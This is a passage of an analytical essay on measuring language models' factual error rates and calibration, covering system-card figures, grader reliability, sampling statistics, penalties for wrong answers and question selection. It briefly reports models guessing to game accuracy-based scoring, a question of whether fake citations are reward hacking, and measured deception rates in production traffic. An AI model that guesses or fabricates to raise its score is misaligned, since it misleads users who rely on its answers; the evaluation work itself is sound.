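We can also check whether gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors on ChatGPT prompts just by saying less. In OpenAI's chart, it averages 7.2 correct claims per reply and o3 averages 7.7. Combined with the error rates, these figures imply about 0.3 wrong claims per reply for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. The new model therefore makes about 0.5 fewer correct claims per reply but also about 0.8 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement for most users.

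The card's reply-level figure is easy to misread because it covers only major errors. It shows that gpt-5-thinking's replies were 78% less likely than o3's to contain one, but at launch OpenAI said they were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. With 7.5 claims per reply and 4.5% of them wrong, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's replies would contain at least one wrong claim if the errors were scattered at random. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but it could still be well above the 4.8% of replies with a major error.

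### Whether to trust the grader

The ChatGPT results depend on a language model with web access, which graded the claims. To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. OpenAI concluded that the grader was good enough to use.

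The argument is plausible, because a model can search for every claim while a tired person may accept a false one. But 75% agreement is low when so few claims are wrong. If people rejected 5% of claims, a grader that accepted everything would agree with them 95% of the time.

The figure is also unlikely to come from a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. The grader rejected only 4.5% of those, so for people to disagree with it on 25%, at least 20.5% of the sample would have to be claims that the grader accepted and people rejected. People would then have found far more errors than the grader, the opposite of what OpenAI saw. The check probably included extra claims that the grader had marked wrong, or claims from weaker models. If so, it doesn't reliably show how often the grader is right about an ordinary claim. Inspecting disagreements also cannot uncover errors that both the grader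 and people missed.

A better check takes one random sample of the claims that the grader rejected and another of those it accepted. Let *q* be the share of all claims that the grader rejects, *v* the share of those that are really wrong, and *m* the share of accepted claims that are wrong. Then

$$\text{true error rate} = q\,v + (1-q)\,m$$

Zhao and colleagues did the first half of this check on *WildHallucinations*. For 50 subjects, they examined by hand the claims their automatic checker had marked as unsupported. Between 19% and 27% of these claims, depending on the model, were not real mistakes. In some cases the checker had retrieved the wrong passage, and in others it had misread the right one.

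Suppose that *v* is 75% and *m* is 1% for OpenAI's grader. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking would then be 4.3%, close to the published 4.5%. If *m* were 3%, the true rate would be 6.2%. Missed errors have a large effect because the grader accepts more than 95% of the claims. They can also distort the comparison between models. With the same *v* and an *m* of 3% for both models, o3's rate would be 12.1%, and the reduction from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would be 49% instead of 65%. The improvement would still be large, but the published 4.5% is less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies.

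### Results in later system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. OpenAI's announcement reported errors in 6.1% of answers, which is compatible with this because most answers contain many claims.

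The December card also gives new results for gpt-5-thinking. According to Aigazine, a news site that reported the chart's figures, 1.1% of the model's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its replies had a major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. An update to the model is unlikely to have cut the first rate to a quarter while raising the second by half, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it split replies into claims. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI warns that safety scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable. The same caution applies to these error rates, and comparing the 4.5% from August with GPT-5.2's 0.8% in December would greatly exaggerate four months of progress.

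The next cards used harder prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for errors. It found that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply. If OpenAI means that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%, a model that made about a quarter more claims per reply would still make almost as many wrong ones.

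In August 2026 OpenAI tested models on factuality-heavy prompts, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. These results are useful for comparing models, but neither card gives an everyday error rate to set beside the 4.5%.

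### How many conversations are enough

If a fraction *p* of all conversations contain a certain failure, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations, enough to rule out rates above roughly 0.003% for any failure that never appeared. That would be very reassuring for a minor error but might not be for a dangerous one, because a product with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 such failures among them.

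The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If 6.3% of the conversations ask for facts, a sample of 100,000 with no observed failures contains about 6,300 factual questions, and the upper bound for those questions is 0.05%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

It assumes that the conversations are independent too. In WildChat, one popular jailbreak prompt appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Claims in the same reply are not independent either, since a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

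$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Here *k* is the number of claims per reply and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same reply. With 7.5 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.3. A sample of 1,000 replies has 7,500 claims but is as informative as about 3,300 independent claims, so the margin of error around an estimate of 4.5% grows from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

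When a sample does contain failures, the required size depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A few hundred replies from each model would be enough to distinguish a rate of 4.8% from one of 22.0%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 5.8% that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.2 Thinking from the 7.3% for gpt-5-thinking, the evaluator would need about 4,300 replies from each model, or fewer if both answered the same prompts.

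### How a sample goes wrong

Filtering is the hardest fault to see from outside, because a filtered set can still consist entirely of real conversations. OpenAI drew its Production Benchmarks, a group of safety tests, from production data, but built them around cases that its models handled badly. In OpenAI's tests for deception, which includes fabricated facts and false claims about using tools, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic but in 5.4% of an adversarial set of production prompts. To detect a filter, an evaluator can compare the sample with the full logs on simple features such as length, language and time of day, and can also test the model on a few hundred of the excluded conversations. If its error rate on those is very different from its error rate on the sample, the exclusions have changed the result.

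An unfiltered sample has the opposite problem, because easy items dilute the error rate. Sheahan and Carroll found that 3% of their WildChat sample consisted of a single greeting. Removing those conversations would barely change the error rate, but requests for stories and slogans dilute it much more. If a model gets 10% of factual questions wrong and 6.3% of conversations contain one, those errors affect about 0.6% of all conversations. That figure will fall if users ask for more poems, even if the model stays the same. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the error rate among replies that contain at least one factual claim.

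Trivial claims have the same effect within a reply. In *WildHallucinations*, the automatic checker divided one paragraph about the University of Cambridge into 33 claims, two of which were that it is a university. If ten of 30 claims are that trivial and two others are wrong, the error rate is 6.7% with the trivial ones and 10% without them.

The way people use models also changes over time. WildChat's original conversations are now more than two years old, and about two-thirds of Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages. Few of these conversations resemble work in which a model uses tools over many steps, and WildChat was a much weaker guide to failures in such work. Newer data isn't always better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used only conversations from before September 2024, because the later data has huge spikes of activity that doesn't look like conversation. Changes in use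 show up as monthly shifts in the mix of topics or lengths. To separate them from a change in the model, an evaluator can run the old model on the new sample.

Even a perfect sample will give a misleadingly low error rate if the grader misses errors about obscure subjects. Thousands of web pages contradict a wrong birth date for a president, but the grader may find none that contradict a wrong one for a village doctor. Models are generally less accurate about obscure subjects, so if the measured error rate falls as subjects become more obscure, the grader is probably missing errors. A more direct test is to take true claims about obscure subjects from reliable documents, change a detail in each and count how many of the false versions the grader catches. The share it misses can replace the guess about *m*, after adjusting for how many claims are false in the first place.

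## How the choice of questions changes scores and measured calibration

An evaluator has to decide how much right answers, wrong answers and abstentions should each count toward a model's score. On a set of hard questions, that decision can determine which model ranks first. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini was more accurate on SimpleQA than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%, but got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model.

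### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Per 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L* and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is 2/49, or about 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any larger penalty. That value is low because o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per 100 but got only two more right.

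To choose *L*, an evaluator can start from how sure a model should be before it answers. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the desired threshold *t* and solving for *L* gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

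If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be 3. This table gives both models' scores per 100 questions.

| Penalty per error | Threshold for answering | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 25% | −1 | 13 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

With a penalty of 1 or more, a model that declined every question would beat both. This is partly because SimpleQA is hard. If a model answered 100 everyday questions and got 95 right, it would score +50 even with a penalty of 9.

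Some evaluators avoid choosing a penalty by reporting an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. Wei and colleagues used it for SimpleQA but warned that it can still reward guessing. If *R* is the share of questions a model gets right and *A* the share it attempts, then F = 2*R*/(1 + *A*), and another guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. The F-score therefore encourages weaker models to guess more, whereas a fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every model.

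### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks set the penalty for wrong answers at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still make things up.

Their account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They imagine a mixture of statements, half valid and half random errors, and use the model's probabilities to sort one kind from the other. They prove that the model will generate errors at least about twice as often as it sorts statements incorrectly. The bound is useful when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. Birthdays are a good example, since no pattern helps a model work out a date it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model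 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Capitals of countries appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But a model graded on accuracy gets its best expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

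They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls this an open rubric and tests it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tests a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

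Without a stated rubric, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of the questions, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

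The same paper reran the comparison between o4-mini and its successor, this time under the name GPT-5-mini. With ordinary prompts, o4-mini was again more accurate, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from its readiness to guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also look sensible, because fewer than one in ten of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right. Answering nearly everything raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9 points.

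These results show that accuracy can penalise a useful change, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), presented as a complement to this work, notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. A model can retrieve little in either case, but the honest answers to the two kinds of question differ.

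Penalties can also cause problems when developers use them in training. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. With a fixed scheme of +1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors, models abstained too much early on and never recovered. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut errors significantly without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. Arora and colleagues also had success with a reward of 0.8 for declining. The results evidently depend on the details of training, and a scoring rule that is fair in a test may not be a good training signal.

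Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not how cautious it is when a user just asks a question.

### How easy questions hide the difference

The gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is large because SimpleQA contains so many questions that neither model can answer. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by 47 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA alone. If nine in ten questions were replaced with easy ones that both models always get right, the lead would shrink to 4.7 points. The break-even penalty would still be 0.04, because the easy questions add the same amount to both scores.

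The order can change if the cautious model is also a little too cautious on easy questions. Suppose o4-mini gets 97% of them right and 3% wrong, while the newer model gets 95% right and 2% wrong, and declines 3%. If *h* is the share of hard questions, the break-even penalty is

$$L = \frac{2}{1+48h}$$

| Share of hard questions | Newer model's lead with a penalty of 1 | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
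| 100% | 47 points | 0.04 |
| 50% | 23 points | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.8 points | 0.34 |
| 2% | about 0 | 1.02 |
| 1% | −0.5 points | 1.35 |

o4-mini has the same two-point lead in accuracy in every row. If only 1% of users' questions are this hard, a penalty of 1 no longer reverses the ranking, although a penalty of 3 still does. Someone choosing a model for mostly easy questions may care more about the 3% that the cautious one needlessly declines.

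### How selection creates overconfidence

The choice of questions can distort measured calibration even more than the score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps all 200 questions the model got wrong and a random 200 of those it got right. On the new test, the model is still 80% confident but only 50% accurate, so it looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

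To generalise, let *p* be the share of answers that are right at some level of confidence before selection. Let *a* be the chance of keeping a question the model answered rightly, and *b* the chance of keeping one it answered wrongly. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

In the example, *a* is 200/800, or 0.25, and *b* is 1, which gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50%. Selection multiplies the odds of being right by *a*/*b*. If that ratio is one quarter at every confidence level, a perfectly calibrated model will produce these results.

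| Confidence | Share right after selection | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 60% | 27% | 33 points |
| 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points |

On a graph of accuracy against confidence, this selection effect looks like ordinary overconfidence, with a curve that falls below the diagonal. The two differ at 100% confidence, where a calibrated model has no wrong answers for the evaluator to keep. Errors at that level are therefore a sign of real overconfidence, provided that the answer key is correct.

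Selection can also make a model look underconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If an evaluator discards half of the 200 questions it got wrong, perhaps because they seemed unclear, measured accuracy rises to 800 out of 900, or 89%.

If the evaluator knows *a* and *b*, they can correct the bias by weighting each question by the inverse of its chance of being kept, as survey researchers do. The 200 right answers each get a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, and the 200 wrong ones each get a weight of 1. The weighted total is 800 right out of 1,000, so accuracy is 80% again. Reweighting fails if the evaluator kept only the failures, because *a* is then zero and there are no right answers left to weight.

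The formula assumes that a model gives the same answer when the evaluator asks again. If the model instead had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly at each attempt, it would get about 320 of the 400 kept questions right on a second run, and selection would make no difference. Real models are somewhere in between, so a fresh run will usually show less false overconfidence than the original. Filtering with a different model also weakens the effect, because the tested model will have failed on only some of the same questions.

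An evaluator can make a test hard without this distortion by choosing questions for a property that the model can recognise, such as an obscure subject. Suppose a model states 30% confidence on questions about village mayors and is right 30% of the time. A test containing only those questions would give it a low score but would not make it look overconfident. The distortion arises when the evaluator chooses questions by whether the answer was wrong, because that information was not available to the model when it stated its confidence.

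Selection affects penalty scores in the same way. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a calibrated model should answer when it is 80% sure, because it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If selection has reduced its accuracy at that confidence level to 50%, it will lose an average of one point per answer. Kalai and colleagues found that all four models they tested scored below zero on SimpleQA with stated penalties of 3 and 9, and interpreted this as strong overconfidence. Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from the way OpenAI chose the questions. But the filter used older models, and the questions are visibly obscure, so a well-calibrated model should have abstained on many of them.

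### The dispute about human overconfidence

Psychologists argued about this problem long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, people answered questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence was usually higher than their average accuracy. Overconfidence grew as questions got harder, and people were sometimes underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to remove the overconfidence.

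Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge well how reliable their knowledge is when the questions are a fair sample of a class they know. In their theory, someone asked which of two German cities is larger first tries to recall the populations. If that fails, they look for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a top-division football team. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this from experience will be about 91% confident in answers based on the cue, and will be right about 91% of the time if the pairs are chosen at random.

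Quiz writers, however, like questions with surprising answers. If a writer keeps every pair where the football cue is misleading and one in five of the others, the cue will be right in only 67% of the pairs kept. Someone who relies on it will look overconfident by 24 points, though their knowledge of German cities is sound. Gigerenzer and colleagues reported two experiments that confirmed their predictions about when overconfidence and the hard-easy effect appear, disappear or reverse. In 1994, the psychologist Peter Juslin similarly attributed overconfidence to the informal way experimenters picked general-knowledge questions.

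Other studies found that random sampling did not remove all of the overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people pay too much attention to how striking evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. They found overconfidence even on randomly drawn pairs of American states when the comparison was difficult. In 1999 Joshua Klayman and colleagues drew questions at random from many topics. Overconfidence was small when people chose between two answers, but much larger when they gave a range that they thought contained the right number. Question selection cannot explain that difference, because it came from how the researchers asked for confidence.

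Predictions about everyday life also count against the idea that question selection alone explains overconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments with more than 10,000 judgments in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour. They were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15%, although the task was not made up of obscure trivia.

Trick questions increase overconfidence. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports four studies of short puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the first two, people who got these puzzles wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. This supports Gigerenzer and colleagues' view of the effect of misleading questions, but it doesn't show that such questions are the only source of overconfidence.

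### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu offered a different explanation in 1994. Confidence is a noisy measure of a person's chance of being right, and noise alone can produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

Suppose half the questions are hard, with a 60% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. A person judges correctly whether a question is hard or easy three times out of four. They report 60% confidence if they think it is hard and 90% if they think it is easy. Their average confidence on the hard questions will be 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5%, or 7.5 points too high. On the easy ones it will be 82.5%, or 7.5 points too low. Across all the questions, confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so the person has no overall bias, but a tester who used only the hard questions would find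 overconfidence.

The person in this example could improve their calibration by allowing for their mistakes in judging difficulty. They are right 82.5% of the time when they think a question is easy and 67.5% of the time when they think it is hard. If they report those figures as their confidence, they will be perfectly calibrated, but the hard-easy effect will be larger. Their average confidence on the hard questions will be 71.25%, which is 11.25 points too high, and their average on the easy ones will be 11.25 points too low.

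This happens because the tester sorts the questions by difficulty, which the person can judge only imperfectly. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* identifies the same cause in experiments where people judge which way dots are moving. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* reproduces the effect with a mathematical model of a decision maker who reasons correctly but isn't sure how strong the signal is. The hard-easy effect alone therefore doesn't show that a person or a language model judges its own knowledge badly.

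Evaluators often measure a question's difficulty for language models by how many other models fail it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested how well signs of a model's uncertainty track this measure on competition maths problems. The correlations ranged from about 0.24 for uncertainty about each next word to 0.57 for solution length, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order. Even with the best of these signals, a calibrated model would look overconfident on the problems that most others fail.

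### The hard-easy effect in eleven models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. They report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, which makes the models overconfident by nine points. Weighting every question equally in their detailed results gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap. The gap differs greatly between the sets. The averages below give each model equal weight.

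| Question set | Task | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 points |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7.2 points |
| BoolQ | True/false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10.4 points |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 68.9% | 52.1% | +16.8 points |
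| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.4 points |

An evaluator using only SAT-EN and SciQ would conclude that models are underconfident. The overall nine-point gap depends on the mix of datasets, and BoolQ and HaluEval together supply more than two-thirds of the questions. HaluEval also differs from the others because the researchers, rather than the model, supplied the answers. They made about half of them false, so the "accuracy" of 52.1% is just the share of true answers. A model that treats most answers as true would look overconfident here, even if that were reasonable elsewhere.

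The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got more than 95% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o and o3 stated nearly the same confidence, 86% and 82%, but GPT-4o got 36% right and o3 got 97%. GPT-4o was therefore overconfident by 50 points and o3 underconfident by 15. Nobody had filtered the puzzles by GPT-4o's errors, so its overconfidence fits poor sensitivity to difficulty better than selection.

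Data cleaning can also affect which questions are included. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". These were too few to change the averages much, but dropping them could make a model that hedged often look more confident than it was.

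The researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from official US life tables. The questions range from easy, such as a 20-year margin for a man who has reached 80, to hard, such as a one-year margin for a 25-year-old.

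For predictions within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but not nearly enough.

Neither selection by outcome nor hidden difficulty can easily explain this. Michael and colleagues did not pick questions that models had got wrong, and the main source of difficulty, the margin, is stated in the question. The result supports one part of Erev and colleagues' account, that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. The overall average still depends on the margins the researchers chose, and LifeEval would have found underconfidence if it had used only 20-year margins.

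The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary ones. The reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average score of 54.2%, while the ordinary models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty closely, and a slope of 1 means it hardly changes. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the ordinary ones 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

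Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their slopes of 0.18 and 0.33 were still well below the ordinary models' average, so memorisation cannot explain the whole advantage. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers excluded responses with any sign of memorisation.

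Sung and colleagues found that models were overconfident early in GRACE's questions, which fits this pattern, though the selection of misleading clues may have contributed. LifeEval is clearer evidence that models don't lower their confidence enough, but predicting ages at death is an unusual task and the results may not apply to factual questions.

### Reading SimpleQA's calibration curves

SimpleQA's calibration curves are hard to interpret because the benchmark combines selection with difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that the curves for stated confidence fell well below the diagonal, but o1-preview's curve for repeated questioning stayed close to it.

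OpenAI's filter favoured questions that GPT-4 models got wrong, so it should have pushed both curves down. If selection were the only problem, and both measures of confidence had been calibrated before the filter, both curves would have fallen by about the same amount. The difference between them supports Klayman and colleagues' finding that measured overconfidence depends on how the researcher asks. The filter also means that o1-preview's good result may not hold on other question sets. If the filter cut the model's odds of being right to a quarter of what they were, an answer that it gave half the time and that was right half the time on SimpleQA would have been right 80% of the time before filtering, so o1-preview would be underconfident by this measure on an unfiltered set.

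Nobody can calculate the real correction from the finished test, because it requires the questions the trainers threw away, along with each model's answers and confidence.

Wei and colleagues also found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family. The hard-easy effect could explain part of this. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and GPT-4o mini only 9%, so the same test was much harder for the smaller model. To compare how well two models judge their own knowledge, an evaluator should choose questions for each model so that both get about the same share right.

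On BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.9% of the questions right and o3 got 86.1%, but Gemini's average confidence was 99.4% and o3's was 82.6%. Gemini was therefore overconfident by about 14.5 points, while o3 was underconfident by about 3.5. Mistakes in the answer key could make both models look more overconfident than they are, but by about the same amount. The models answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, so question selection and difficulty can't easily explain the 17-point difference in confidence, and most of it must come from the models themselves.

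## Combining a stress test with a representative sample

A representative sample can show how often users get wrong answers, and a stress test can find failures that the sample is too small to contain. An evaluator who wants both can run two separate tests, or draw one sample that overrepresents hard questions and correct for this when estimating the error rate.

### The case for using both

The argument for using both a stress test and a representative sample is older than ChatGPT. Researchers used to test language software mainly on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the training dataset. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy on such data often overstates how well a model works and doesn't show where it fails.

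The CheckList method adds small targeted tests to an evaluation. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple sentences with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another. The third makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. Templates turn one sentence pattern into hundreds of cases.

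Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models they had trained to judge whether a text was positive or negative. On held-out film reviews that contained a negation, BERT was wrong 8.5% of the time and RoBERTa 6.1%. On sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT was wrong 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Both results can be right, because few film reviews are likely to contain such a sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore meant CheckList to complement benchmark datasets.

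In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to software that detects hate speech. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate, and wrote 29 tests, 11 of which use harmless text that resembles hate. Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw unit, wrongly flagged 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die." Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one weakness, so developers still need held-out examples of real hate speech.

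Held-out data can represent only the dataset it came from, not how people use the model. Chatbot developers can get a more representative sample from their own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use random samples of ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave, and keep stress tests for failures too rare to appear in the samples. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the cutoff for these rare failures at about one in 200,000 messages.

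That work is mainly about misbehaviour, but two of its 20 categories, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, are close to this subject. The argument also applies to factual knowledge because a sample of real queries will contain few of the obscure questions that test whether a model recognises its own ignorance, while a set made up of such questions does not measure how often users ask them. OpenAI in effect used both methods when it reported error rates on ChatGPT prompts and on SimpleQA in the GPT-5 system card.

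### Objections

Two tests take more work than one, but targeted tests can be quick. A Microsoft team spent about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues testing a commercial product that it had already tested extensively, and found many new bugs. In a separate study, people given CheckList's list of abilities and templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for people with no CheckList guidance. Factual questions take longer to write, because each answer needs a source and a second person to check it. OpenAI considers custom test sets much more laborious than sampled conversations, which need a one-time infrastructure setup. Outsiders without access to the conversation logs may find a representative sample harder to produce than a targeted test.

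Splitting a fixed grading budget does little damage to the sample. Suppose that 2.4% of replies are wrong and an evaluator can afford to grade 2,000. If 500 of those go to a stress test, the standard error of the estimated error rate rises from 0.34 to 0.40 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth if the evaluator repeated the sampling many times.)

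A more serious objection is that a developer with two results can advertise whichever looks better. If two models are equally good, and each test is equally likely to favour either one, the newer model will win at least one of two independent tests 75% of the time. The choice can matter a lot, as with the GPT-5 card's reductions of 65% on ChatGPT prompts and 13% on SimpleQA.

Averaging the two results would avoid choosing between them, but the average would be meaningless. For gpt-5-thinking, it would combine 4.5% of claims and 40% of answers into 22%, which describes neither ChatGPT's users nor SimpleQA. It is better to decide before testing which result will support which claim, then publish both. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes.

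Critics can also object that stress-test questions aren't a sample from any real population. In HateCheck, 68.8% of the cases are hateful, compared with 5.8% and 5.0% in two widely used datasets of real tweets, and overall scores depend heavily on that share. Perspective got 76.6% of the cases right, while its rival SiftNinja got 33.2% because it labelled nearly everything harmless. If only 5% of the cases were hateful, Perspective would score 50% and SiftNinja 83%. These recalculated scores wouldn't describe real use either, because Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless cases to look like hate, and most ordinary posts are much easier to classify.

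In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection, that searching for prompts that make a model fail can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice." They are right about frequency, but the evaluator can search the logs for similar questions to find out whether a failure matters to users.

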